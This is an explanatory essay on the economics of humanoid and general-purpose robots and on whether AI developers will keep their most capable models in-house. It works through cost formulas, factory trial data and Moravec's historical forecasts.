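# Would firms mass-produce capable robots, or keep advanced AI in the laboratory?

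## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, and AI can control it. Companies in the United States and China now develop both, and they have to decide how many robots to build and who may use their best AI.

Two predictions about those decisions conflict. The mass-production prediction is that firms will build autonomous, general-purpose robots by the million, because an hour of machine work will cost less than an hour of human work. The laboratory prediction is that the most capable systems will stay with the organisations that made them. Those organisations might want to protect a commercial advantage, fear accidents and lawsuits, or have moral doubts about selling such a system at all.

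The case for mass production starts from what a very capable AI could do. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job would already have mastered real-time control and spatial reasoning, so it could operate machinery if given access to it. Robots would then be one more product for industry to make, and he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Moravec (1993) expressed a similar hope in *The Age of Robots*, where he likened a mass-produced "universal robot" to the personal computer.

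On the other side, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will first go to work inside the companies that develop them. By late 2026 some of those companies' own staff were discussing something stronger. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports* relays an account, based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, of a debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI developers, over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. (A frontier model is one among the most capable in existence at a given date.)

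Both predictions can sound right because they are largely about different things. Binder asks what machine labour would be worth to a whole economy, whereas the laboratory prediction concerns what one firm does with its best system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also predicts only that companies will use their systems in-house first. A company that does so for some months and then sells the model fits that prediction without preventing mass production. The predictions conflict only if companies keep their models in-house permanently, or for a very long time, and if useful robots need those models, which a robot that folds laundry may not.

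### Copying a model and building a body

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. During training, the developer uses huge quantities of data to adjust those numbers until the model performs well. The developer can then create a second working copy without more training by loading the same file onto another set of chips, paying only for the chips and their electricity. A robot body can't be copied this way, because a factory has to make and assemble the parts of the thousandth robot just as it did for the first.

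The number of copies that can run at once depends on the stock of chips. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how much text OpenAI's GPT-5 model could generate in a day and divided it by the amount needed to match one person's eight-hour working day. The median answer was about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware behind them was equivalent to some 480,000 of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor. The median is therefore roughly 15 workers per chip, but the interval is wide enough that the true ratio could be below one or in the hundreds. Epoch AI warned against reading the result as 7 million jobs, because it covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do. On those tasks, GPT-5 would cost much less than a person. It would cost $1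 to $10 for an hour of debugging, for which a software engineer might earn $50 to $100.

Copies are not free. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the price of AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, with demand still ahead of supply. A small humanoid can cost less. Binder gives a price of about $13,500 for the child-sized G1 from Unitree, a Chinese robot maker. But a chip in a data centre can serve a customer in Lisbon one minute and one in Osaka the next, and it can run a better model next year. A robot body can also take new software, but it works in one place at a time, and new software can't make its wrist stronger.

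The price of using a model is also falling unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026) reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance, measured on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023. Batteries, which every mobile robot needs, have never become cheaper nearly that fast. The benchmarks include no physical work, so the figure is weak evidence of how quickly robot labour will become cheaper.

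The number of robots grows only as fast as factories can build them. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* describes one of the quicker cases. PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker of consumer robots, said in November 2026 that it had gone from 5,000 units to 10,000 in 14 days, or about 360 robots a day. Each one needed its own motors and battery, and a robot often needs its own computer as well. The humanoid Iron, from the Chinese carmaker Xpeng, carries three of the company's AI chips, according to TechCentral.ie's *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*. The buyer of such a robot pays for both the body and the hardware that runs its copy of the software.

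### Four separate choices

"Robots or laboratory" sounds like one decision, but a firm that develops advanced AI makes at least four.

One question is whether the system gets a body. Bryson (2010) pointed out that software without a body can still have physical effects, because a digital agent can buy goods over the internet, which somebody then moves. A metal robot can do this too, and can also wash a window or break a dish directly. For much valuable work, such as design, purchasing or scheduling, the firm may see no reason to pay for a body.

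A firm that gives its AI a body must choose between a general-purpose and a special-purpose robot. A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks when its owner changes only its instructions. A special-purpose robot suits one task or a narrow family of tasks, because of its design or the tools fitted to it. A humanoid, a robot with roughly human shape and reach, is one possible form of general-purpose robot. So far factories have mostly bought robots of other shapes. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα*, an account of Chinese robot factories, reports that plants in China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, mainly mechanical arms and automated systems, and that more than two million were already at work there. It gives an estimate that Chinese firms made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, or about one for every 23 industrial robots installed the year before. Other estimates differ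 because companies do not agree on what counts as a humanoid.

Autonomy is the share of its work that a machine does without a person directing, correcting or remotely operating it. Binder notes that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that machines can do skilled physical work with very little autonomy. Viewers can therefore learn little about a robot's autonomy from a video of it clearing a table until the maker discloses whether someone was controlling it.

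The firm also decides whether to sell the system or keep it, and this applies to robots as well as software. Tesla began making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in 2026, but La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* (2026) reports that the 2026 units stay inside the company for tests and data collection. Tesla plans to lease later batches to companies with similar factories and warehouses. A firm can evidently put a robot into series production and still keep the units in-house, at least for a while.

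Firms can combine these choices. Xpeng intends to use its Iron robot as a sales assistant in its own shops from early 2027 and to put it on general sale in the second quarter. A company could also sell robots but run the model that plans their work only on its own servers, in which case both predictions would be correct.

### Degrees of confinement

Keeping AI in the laboratory can mean several things, especially for software. Here, "confinement" means any arrangement that keeps a system from general use, and there are three degrees of it.

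- Closed testing: the developer trains and examines a system but puts it to little or no regular work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an Anthropic system known only as Model 1, which the company does not expect to deploy widely either outside or inside. It is a near fit, since "widely" leaves room for some use.
- Internal use: the organisation that built the system uses it, without sale or access for outsiders. Anthropic's staff use the more capable Model 2 heavily, and the company has no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).
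- Restricted access: selected outsiders may use the system. In April 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to more than 40 organisations, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported.

An AI system is in general release, rather than confined, when any customer who accepts the terms can use it. One example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November after holding back the previous version (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Even after general release, customers normally buy answers from a model running on the developer's computers. Only developers of "open-weight" models publish the model file itself.

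The degrees can overlap. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as heavily used in-house while certain customers also had access to it. Developers can also make money from restricted access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that AI developers were converging on "selective access" to control their most cyber-capable models while still selling them. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* mentions another option under consideration, offering advanced systems only through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications.

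A company can put a model to work internally without selling it. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. *Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives Anthropic's figure for its whole Claude model family, which the company says wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its production software in May 2026. That figure is the company's own count and includes the work of versions that anyone can buy. Code is also only part of what a company does, and people still decide what to build.

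METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has since announced a 14-day wait before newly trained AI may help with research on future models. The rule suggests that internal use is important to the company. A confined system could therefore come to do most of its maker's work without any outsider using it.

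An AI system can be dangerous even if it stays in the laboratory. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that using a model internally can create unacceptable risks, and that even storing one might, because somebody could steal it.

### Some economic vocabulary

A *fixed cost* stays the same however much a firm produces, and a *marginal cost* is the cost of one more unit. A robot's design and factory equipment are fixed costs, while the motors, battery and assembly time for each additional robot are marginal costs. For an AI model, training is the fixed cost, and the chip time to run it is most of the marginal cost. A firm that has spent heavily on training has good reason to look for many customers, because each one helps it recover that spending. But when chips are scarce, selling chip time to customers leaves less for the firm's own engineers.

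*Capital* means durable things that help produce other things, and *depreciation* is the value they lose as they wear out or go out of date. A $30,000 robot that lasts five years and has no resale value depreciates by $6,000 a year on average. Binder counts both robots and computer chips as capital goods. He also observes that most reinvestment in today's economy replaces worn-out capital rather than adding to the stock. Similarly, some of the robots a manufacturer announces it has built will only replace older ones.

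Two inputs are *substitutes* if having more of one reduces the need for the other, and *complements* if having more of one makes the other more useful. A shelf-stacking robot is a substitute for workers who stack shelves and a complement to the technician who repairs it. The distinction matters most when machines can do nearly everything. If people still had to handle one task in 20, Binder estimates, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because the people freed from the other 19 could move to the one that remained. This assumes that they are able and willing to do it, and retraining a warehouse worker as an electrician, for example, takes time.

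*Private benefit* goes to whoever makes a decision, while *social benefit* counts everyone the decision affects. A warehouse that replaces its night shift with robots keeps the saved wages, while the dismissed workers and taxpayers bear part of the cost. A decision can also benefit other people more than the firm that makes it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 of "costly delays" to the company's launches, as Scripps News reported. If those delays make an accident less likely, Anthropic bears the cost and mostly other people benefit. Economists expect firms left to themselves to do too little of anything that they pay for but that mostly benefits others. This is one argument for the stronger risk-assessment rules that Amodei asked for in the same essay, which would also cover models used internally.

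## What an hour of robot work costs

A warehouse owner thinking of buying a robot will want to compare the cost of an hour of its work with the cost of an hour of an employee's. The employee's hour costs the wage plus payroll tax, insurance and paid leave. For the robot, the owner spreads its price over the hours it will work, adds the running costs, and adjusts for how much it gets done in an hour. The result is the cost per human-equivalent hour, which is what the firm spends on robots to get as much work as one person does in an hour.

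### The formula

Cost per human-equivalent hour = [(P × (r + 1/L) + M) / H + s/k] / q

- P is the price of the robot plus installation.
- r is the yearly interest rate, which covers the cost of tying up money in the robot.
- L is the robot's life in years, so the robot loses 1/L of its price each year.
- M is yearly upkeep, such as repairs, software and electricity.
- H is the number of hours the robot works in a year.
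- s is a supervisor's hourly wage, and k is the number of robots that one supervisor looks after.
- q is relative productivity, the output of one robot hour divided by the output of one human hour on the same task.

This example uses round numbers that do not describe any particular product. A robot costs $60,000 including installation, the interest rate is 10%, and the robot lasts three years. Each year, interest comes to $6,000, depreciation to $20,000 and upkeep to $5,000, for a total of $31,000. The robot works two eight-hour shifts on 250 days a year, or 4,000 hours, so each hour costs $7.75. A supervisor who earns $40 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $4 to each robot hour, for a total of $11.75.

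If the robot is half as productive as a person, the firm needs two robot hours, at $11.75 each, to replace one human hour and pays $23.50. If the robot is a quarter as productive, the firm pays $47. The robot breaks even with a worker who costs $30 an hour when it is about 39% as productive as the worker (11.75 divided by 30).

The formula slightly overstates the interest because it charges 10% on the full price every year, although the robot loses value. A loan with three equal yearly payments would cost about $24,100 a year instead of $26,000, or about 50 cents less per robot hour. But the formula leaves out the damage a robot does when it drops a part or stops a production line.

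The table below changes one input at a time and keeps relative productivity at 0.5. The last column instead gives the relative productivity at which the robot would match a $30-an-hour worker on cost.

| Illustrative case | Cost per robot hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Break-even productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $11.75 | $23.50 | 0.39 |
| Price of $30,000, not $60,000 | $8.50 | $17.00 | 0.28 |
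| Life of one year, not three | $21.75 | $43.50 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 hours a year, not 4,000 | $19.50 | $39.00 | 0.65 |
| One robot per supervisor, not ten | $47.75 | $95.50 | 1.59 |

Halving the robot's price saves $6.50 per human-equivalent hour, while doubling its relative productivity to 1 saves $11.75, because every cost is divided by relative productivity. Supervision can also cost more than the machine. Even if the robots and their upkeep were free, a supervisor paid $40 an hour would have to oversee at least three half-speed robots for their work to cost less than that of a $30-an-hour worker.

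### Can a robot pay for itself in six weeks?

In August 2026 Binder estimated that a $30,000 robot, working around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, could pay for itself in six weeks. The arithmetic is right, since the price equals 1,000 hours of wages and a week has 168 hours. But the estimate assumes that the robot works at human speed, never stops and costs nothing beyond its purchase price. It also assumes a job that is staffed around the clock, which takes more than four full-time employees. If the robot replaces one person who works 40 hours a week, it takes 25 weeks to pay for itself.

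Other costs lengthen the payback period further. With the upkeep and supervision costs from the worked example, a robot half as productive as a person would take about 17 weeks to pay back $30,000 if it worked around the clock, and 87 weeks if it worked a single shift. At a quarter of human productivity, a single-shift robot would take about 13 years, much longer than it is likely to last.

Binder assumes human-level performance because he is writing about robots controlled by an AI that can do any remote job. If that assumption holds, even 25 weeks is a quick return, so his argument that firms would want such robots does not depend on the six-week estimate. But that estimate does not apply to the robots that factories can buy now.

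### The trial at BMW

One of the better-documented factory trials took place in 2025 at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure, took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* says the trial lasted 11 months, with more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. BMW Group reports ten months and nearly the same totals for hours and parts. Both companies say the robot worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

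At 50 hours a week, one robot reaches 1,250 hours in 25 weeks. That is closer to the six months of daily running that Figure mentions than to ten or 11 months, so the longer periods probably include preparation and practice. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the robot had practised only outside production hours until some time in March, when a single robot began doing the same limited task during production hours. Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, had claimed in February that a "fleet" was already at work at BMW.

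The totals come to about 72 parts an hour, or one every 50 seconds. The robot loaded three parts in each cycle, so it averaged 150 seconds per cycle, whereas Figure's requirement was 84 seconds. This does not show that the robot was too slow, because 90,000 parts for 30,000 cars is three parts per car, and the robot may have spent much of its time waiting for the next car. As Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* points out, the figures are evidence of the robot's endurance but don't measure its speed against a person's. Neither company has said how long an employee takes to load the same parts, so outsiders cannot calculate relative productivity from this trial.

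Figure also aimed for more than 99% correct placement per shift, without anyone having to pause or reset the robot. It published these targets but not the rates it achieved. BMW wrote that the trial had shown "measurable added value" but did not publish the measurements. Figure wants to sell robots and BMW wants a reputation as a leader in manufacturing technology, so both had reasons to present the trial as a success.

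Even less data is available on the follow-up. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that the newer Figure 03 would start sorting parts into a trolley in the order the assembly line uses them. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* describes a first demonstration of this job. Neither account gives a speed or a failure rate. BMW also scheduled a pilot at its Leipzig plant for summer 2026, in which AEON, a wheeled humanoid from the technology company Hexagon, would work in battery assembly and component manufacturing.

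### How fast robots work beside people

In January 2026 Michael Tam, chief brand officer of the Chinese robot maker UBTech, said that its Walker S2 humanoid was 30 to 50% as productive as a human, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control (*Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer*, The Irish Times, 2026). His estimate is more credible than most sellers' figures because it is unflattering to his own product. In the worked example, the robot would cost $39 per human-equivalent hour at 30% productivity and $23.50 at 50%, compared with $30 for the human worker.

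UBTech's robots have improved. China Daily (2025) reports that an earlier model, the Walker S Lite, reached only 20% of human efficiency while moving materials for 21 days at a Geely car factory in July 2024. UBTech hopes to reach 80% by 2027, which would lower the cost in the example to about $14.70. According to The Irish Times, Kelvin Lau, an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets, thinks 80% might be enough for factories, since robots take no breaks or holidays. The formula already counts that advantage in the hours worked per year, so a buyer who also raised the productivity figure for it would be counting it twice.

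Timings from other factories mostly fall in UBTech's present range. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a workshop of the Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng, where 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics load parts into machines. A robot takes 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle and a skilled worker takes about 15, so the robot's relative productivity is roughly 0.4. The company wants to cut the robots' time to 15 seconds.

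Journalists from Le Café du Geek, who had less stake in the result, timed a robot at a Spanish plant of Novares, a French maker of plastic car parts. *On a vu un robot humanoïde travailler dans une usine automobile* describes their visit at the end of a three-month trial, when they watched a Unitree G1-D, a robot with a humanoid upper body, move parts from a conveyor belt into a crate. They counted about 15 seconds per part and judged the robot at least three times slower than a person, so its relative productivity was at most about 0.33. The robot moved quickly but stood still for several seconds between parts while its software analysed the scene. The journalists saw no errors, but they watched only a demonstration and did not say how they had timed the human worker.

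One seller claims that its robot works faster than a person. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that the G2, from PIABOT Robotics, tapped holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. That would be a relative productivity of 1.4, though "as little as" suggests the best cycle rather than the average, and the task is one repeated operation on one kind of part. Relative productivity depends on both the robot and the task, so a firm cannot assume that the 1.4 for seat-belt parts would apply to stacking boxes.

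The pace of the surrounding line also affects the figure. The journalists noted that production lines at the Novares plant do not turn out parts very quickly, so a robot can be useful there without matching a person's top speed. If a part arrives only every 15 seconds, a person at the conveyor also moves only four a minute, and the robot's relative productivity at that spot is close to 1. But a person can do something else between parts. Centrum.cz similarly reports that at Spartanburg, the people around the robot switched between tasks and dealt with problems outside its instructions.

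### Failures and the people who fix them

A robot's failure rate matters to its owner mainly because a person has to step in when a task fails. The number of robots one person can supervise depends on how many tasks each robot attempts per hour, what share fail, and how long each failure takes to fix.

Siemens (2026) tested a wheeled humanoid from the British company Humanoid at its electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot moved 60 containers an hour, worked for more than eight hours and succeeded in more than 90% of its autonomous picks and placements. At exactly 90%, it would fail six times an hour. If each failure took, say, two minutes of an employee's time, one robot would need 12 minutes of supervision every hour, and a supervisor could look after five at most. With five robots per supervisor instead of ten, the cost in the worked example rises to $31.50 at half of human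 productivity, slightly more than the worker's $30.

Siemens did not say how many failures the robot corrected by itself, so the real burden may have been much lighter. It also gave no human speed for comparison. Siemens sells the software and networks that connect such robots to a factory, so it was more than a customer.

The Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng succeed more than 98% of the time, according to City News Service. At that rate, a robot that completes a cycle every 35 to 40 seconds fails about twice an hour, and on the same two-minute assumption one person could handle about 15 robots. The practical limit would be lower because failures will sometimes coincide. The installation cost should also include the work needed to reach 98%. The robots' hands could not hold the parts steadily at first, and engineers put them through about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice. Oil stains, changing light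 and people walking past then caused problems that laboratory tests had not fully reproduced.

Success rates near 100% can also mislead. A robot that loaded 240 sets of parts in a ten-hour shift, about the average pace at BMW, could meet Figure's 99% target and still get two sets wrong. If each error needed a person to step in, the robot would miss Figure's other target of no interventions. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports a 99.9% success rate over 140 continuous hours on an electronics line for another Chinese robot named G2, made by AGIBOT. That is much better than the rates above, but it is a seller's figure for one production line.

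Homes are much harder. Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes that were new to them (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The jobs were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%. If an unfinished job is worth nothing to the owner, a robot as fast as a person would have a relative productivity of only 0.56. The owner would also have to finish the other 44% of the jobs.

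### Hours, batteries and working life

The worked example assumes 4,000 working hours a year, far more than the robots worked in the trials. Figure 02 ran for about 1,250 hours in its 10 or 11 months at BMW. The 15 Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng ran for around 1,000 hours in a year. This seems to be their combined total, because they completed just over 60,000 parts, or about one per minute of running time. That would be about 67 hours per robot. Trial robots spend a lot of time in training and adjustment, so they may be able to work longer, but a buyer who plans on 4,000 hours is relying on a forecast.

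Battery life may limit how many hours a robot can work, and published figures differ. The Robot Report, citing Agility Robotics, gives about 22 hours on a charge for the newest version of Digit, the American company's warehouse robot. Sacra, an investment research site, gives only two to three hours of heavy use for Digit, or up to eight hours of lighter work, perhaps for an older version. If a robot had to charge for one hour after every three hours of work, it could work 12 hours of a 16-hour day, or 3,000 hours a year. In the example, the cost at half of human productivity would rise from $23.50 to about $28.70. UBTech's Walker S2 can change its own battery, which allows it to run almost continuously, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China.

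Robots may also leave service long before they wear out. Figure began retiring its entire Figure 02 fleet once Figure 03 was available, soon after the BMW trial ended. Agility assumes a five-year life for Digit. However, in *Agility Robotics*, an investor's reading of the company's accounts, Sankar (2026) found a $2.8 million write-down on equipment that was mostly robots at customers' sites. He suspects that Agility was removing older robots from its books before they reached five years. This is an inference, because the accounts don't list what was written down. In the table, shortening a robot's life from three years to one raises the cost from $23.50 to $43.50.

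In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee, a journalist, emphasises the body. He argues that a robot that had to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor had worn out would not be economically viable, however well it moved. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the "brain" is more likely to be the main obstacle, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. In the formula, Lee's worries concern working life, upkeep and hours, whereas better software would mostly raise relative productivity and the number of robots per supervisor.

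There is some evidence that hardware failures and slow software both limit how much work a robot does. The forearm was the part of Figure 02 that failed most often at BMW, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. At Novares, the arm moved fast enough, but the software caused a delay. A firm needs both the hardware and the software to improve, because even a robot with good software can't earn back its purchase price while it is away for repair.

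### What a robot costs to rent

Agility has published unusually detailed prices because it plans to go public and had to file its finances with the American regulator. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, describes two options for the latest Digit. A customer can rent one for about $8,500 a month, including software and maintenance, plus $25,000 for deployment. Buying one costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance.

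By the formula, buying Digit costs $102,000 a year at 10% interest and with Agility's assumed life of five years. Renting it for a year costs the same before the deployment fee. Over 4,000 hours, that is $25.50 an hour, or $29.50 with the supervisor from the worked example. Digit would therefore have to work at almost human speed to compete with a worker who costs $30 an hour. At half human speed, it would cost $59 to do what a person does in an hour.

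Sankar compares the rent with American warehouse wages. He puts the full cost of a warehouse worker at roughly $24 to $28 an hour, starting from a median wage of about $18.38. A rented Digit that works one shift, five days a week, costs about $49 an hour. Its hourly cost falls to the worker's at around 300 to 350 hours of use a month, or two shifts.

That comparison treats an hour of Digit's work as equal to an hour of a person's, and Sankar notes that the robot's throughput will affect whether customers renew. If Digit worked at half of human speed, it would need to run about 650 hours a month to work as cheaply as a person who costs $26 an hour, and a month has about 730 hours. Below about 45% of human speed, it couldn't match that person's cost even if it never stopped. These figures exclude the deployment fee and any supervision.

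The prices are illustrative, and Agility cautions that real contracts could differ. The filing gives a price for only one completed sale, of five robots at $210,000 each. The buyer was an investor in Agility, so the sale is weak evidence of what an unconnected customer would pay. Agility's largest order, for 1,000 rented robots, gives the customer rights to buy Agility shares, so the effective rent is below $8,500.

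An order also does not prove that a robot is cheaper than a person. Tam told the Financial Times, in the article that The Irish Times reprinted, that manufacturers were racing to order humanoids to avoid falling behind competitors. In the same article, Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis said that most humanoids deployed in China were in government-sponsored research centres, which "doesn't really mean anything about commercial operations".

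### The inputs still missing

None of the companies running these trials has published a full set of inputs for one working robot. UBTech gives a range for relative productivity but no record of failures. Siemens gives a success rate without a human baseline, and Agility gives prices without a speed. The most serious gap is in supervision, which the table shows can multiply the cost fourfold. No company here has said how many robots one employee looks after, or how many minutes an hour staff spend helping them. None has published repair records either. Agility sets its fee at $36,000 a year, but Sankar reports that the company expects to spend only about $15,000 a year on servicing a robot.

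Sellers' payback claims are therefore hard to check. Aitu, a Chinese company that makes sewing robots, estimates that its machine could pay for itself in about 18 months, according to Xinhua, but there is no price, wage or yearly hours in the Xinhua report. The robots are still in production trials, and Aitu reports a 97% success rate in separating pieces of fabric, for one type of product and fabric. Centrum.cz found that nobody had yet publicly demonstrated a payback on a factory line.

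AGIBOT has proposed a partial remedy, a new measure called "Worken" that multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous working hours and by their output relative to a benchmark for the task (PYMNTS, *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*). If the benchmark is a person's output, Worken is the total number of human-equivalent hours a fleet delivers, which is more informative than a count of robots shipped. To work out the cost of each hour, a buyer would still need the price of the fleet, its repair bills and the wages of the people who look after it.

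## One general machine or many special ones

A factory can work out whether a robot that only loads sheet metal would pay for itself. The value of a general-purpose robot also includes the other jobs it could do, for that factory and for other buyers. If one machine could load metal, stack boxes and clean a canteen, its maker could sell it to factories, warehouses and schools, perhaps for less than each would pay for a specialized machine.

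### Four premises

Designing a robot is a fixed cost, and a general design spreads that cost over many tasks. The maker of a towel-folding machine can recover its design cost only from customers who need towels folded.

A single product can also reach a high volume if many kinds of buyer want it. Moravec expected universal robots to grow rapidly in number and fall in cost because they would have so many uses.

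The third premise is that a buyer can give the robot new work. When a carmaker drops a model, the tools it bought for that model may be worth little, but a general robot can move to another line.

Finally, people have built workplaces to fit human bodies. Moravec wanted a robot of roughly human size, shape and strength, so that it could move through and reach into the same spaces as people. It also had to use stairs, or it would be stuck on one floor.

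In *The Case for General-Purpose Robots Over Special-Purpose Robots*, Geordie Rose, a co-founder and former chief executive of the robot maker Sanctuary AI, compares general-purpose robots to general-purpose computer processors. He recalls that some early computers did only one thing, such as calculating the paths of bombs. General processors were worse at any single calculation, but he says they won because people wanted computers that could do many things. His father bought a home computer for spreadsheets, and Rose, then 12, wanted it for a game.

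Rose advocates general-purpose robots, but he concedes that a special-purpose solution is always better at its own problem. He also concedes that past attempts at a general robot failed because robots, unlike processors, don't work in a stable, engineered world. The owner of a special-purpose robot can arrange its surroundings so that the same part always arrives in the same place.

The first premise also assumes that new tasks are cheap to add. A computer owner can install a second program at little cost, but a robot may need a different tool and months of training for a second job. Moravec himself expected every application to need its own complex software, and some to need special attachments.

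### Moravec's forecast and what happened to it

The comparison with personal computers goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted that mass-produced robots would do in the physical world what personal computers do with data. He expected them to start in factories and reach some households once they were cheap enough. He also expected many uses to surprise their inventors, and his own suggestions included weeding lawns, hooking rugs and investigating bomb threats.

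He predicted that the first generation, between 2000 and 2010, would move around and handle most objects but follow rigid programs. Robots of the 2010s would learn from success and failure, and those of the 2020s would rehearse a task in simulation before trying it. In the 2030s, robots would reason and have most human abilities.

The first generation of universal robots did not arrive on time. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) moved the date for the first broadly competent ones to "perhaps by 2020", although his later Scientific American article, *Rise of the Robots* (2008), gives "perhaps by 2010". In 2003 he described a person-sized machine that its owner could program for "almost any simple chore". No robot was close to that by late 2026, when Figure's humanoids were still failing 44% of their trials at three household jobs.

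Computing power, which Moravec thought was the main obstacle, grew as he had expected. In 1991 he estimated that a universal robot would need a billion operations per second, and by 2003 personal computers commonly reached that speed. By then he thought the robot would need ten times as much, and in 2008 he said 20 times. He may have been right that computing power mattered and wrong about how much a robot needed. But he attributed the poor sales of early mobile robots mostly to problems with installation and reliability.

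Several small American companies began selling robots for transport, cleaning and security in the 1980s. The robots often cost more than $50,000, and an expert had to install them. No company sold more than a few dozen in a decade. Customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs. Moravec concluded that a robot had to run for about six months before its owner would forgive a failure. He co-founded a company, Seegrid, to make robots that were easier to install. He expected its first product in about a year, but by late 2007, more than four years later, Seegrid had sold only its first dozen robots.

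Moravec also expected reasoning to come to robots last, in the 2030s, but it has come first, in software. Binder notes that AI systems have begun to produce original proofs for long-standing open problems in mathematics, while robots still struggle with bed sheets. Moravec had given a good explanation in 1991. Evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is a recent human skill and, he argued, an easier one for machines.

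### When does the special machine win?

Suppose that a special-purpose machine costs $10,000 to make, plus $5 million of engineering for each new task. A general-purpose robot costs $30,000 to make, and its maker has spent $2 billion on development, which it divides equally among all the robots it sells. The special machine is cheaper when a task needs more than this many units:

Break-even units = $5 million / ($30,000 + $2 billion / N − $10,000)

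N is the total number of general robots sold across all tasks. If N is one million, each robot carries $2,000 of development cost and costs $32,000 in total, which is $22,000 more than a special machine costs to build. Dividing the special machine's $5 million development cost by $22,000 gives about 227, so the special machine is cheaper for a task that needs more units than that. If N is only 10,000, each general robot carries $200,000 of development cost, and the special machine is cheaper above about 23 units.

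These are round numbers for illustration. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Illustrative case | Cost of general robots per special machine replaced | Special machine wins above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 general robots sold | $230,000 | 23 units |
| 100,000 sold | $50,000 | 125 units |
| 1 million sold | $32,000 | 227 units |
| 1 million sold, at $15,000 each to make | $17,000 | 714 units |
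| 1 million sold, but two needed to match one special machine | $64,000 | 93 units |
| 1 million sold, but special engineering costs only $1 million per task | $32,000 | 45 units |

Spreading the development cost over more robots eventually stops helping. Even if the maker sold an unlimited number, the break-even would rise only to 250 units, because the general robot would still cost $20,000 more to make. After the first million robots, the maker gains more from cutting production costs than from selling more.

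The result also implies that the robot would have to be versatile. If special machines take every task that needs more than 227 units, a million general robots would have to be used in at least 4,400 tasks. If the average task needs 20 robots, the number rises to 50,000 tasks. A robot that does ten tasks well could reach a million units only if nobody could build a good special machine for those tasks.

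Reassignment makes the general robot much more competitive when jobs are short. Suppose that both machines last five years but the task ends after one, leaving the special machine worthless. If a million general robots are sold, each costs $32,000, so a year's use costs $6,400. The special machine costs $10,000 to make, so the general robot is cheaper however many units the task needs. If the task lasts two years, the special machine is cheaper above about 1,800 units. These figures favor the general robot because they assume that reassigning it costs nothing, when engineers may have to retrain it.

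Generality therefore pays at scale, but someone has to buy the first robots before production reaches that scale. A maker that charges $32,000 from the start and stops at 10,000 robots recovers only $20 million of its $2 billion. If it charges $230,000 instead, it will lose most buyers whose task needs more than about two dozen machines. Investors or governments can cover the shortfall, or the maker can look for customers who have no good alternative.

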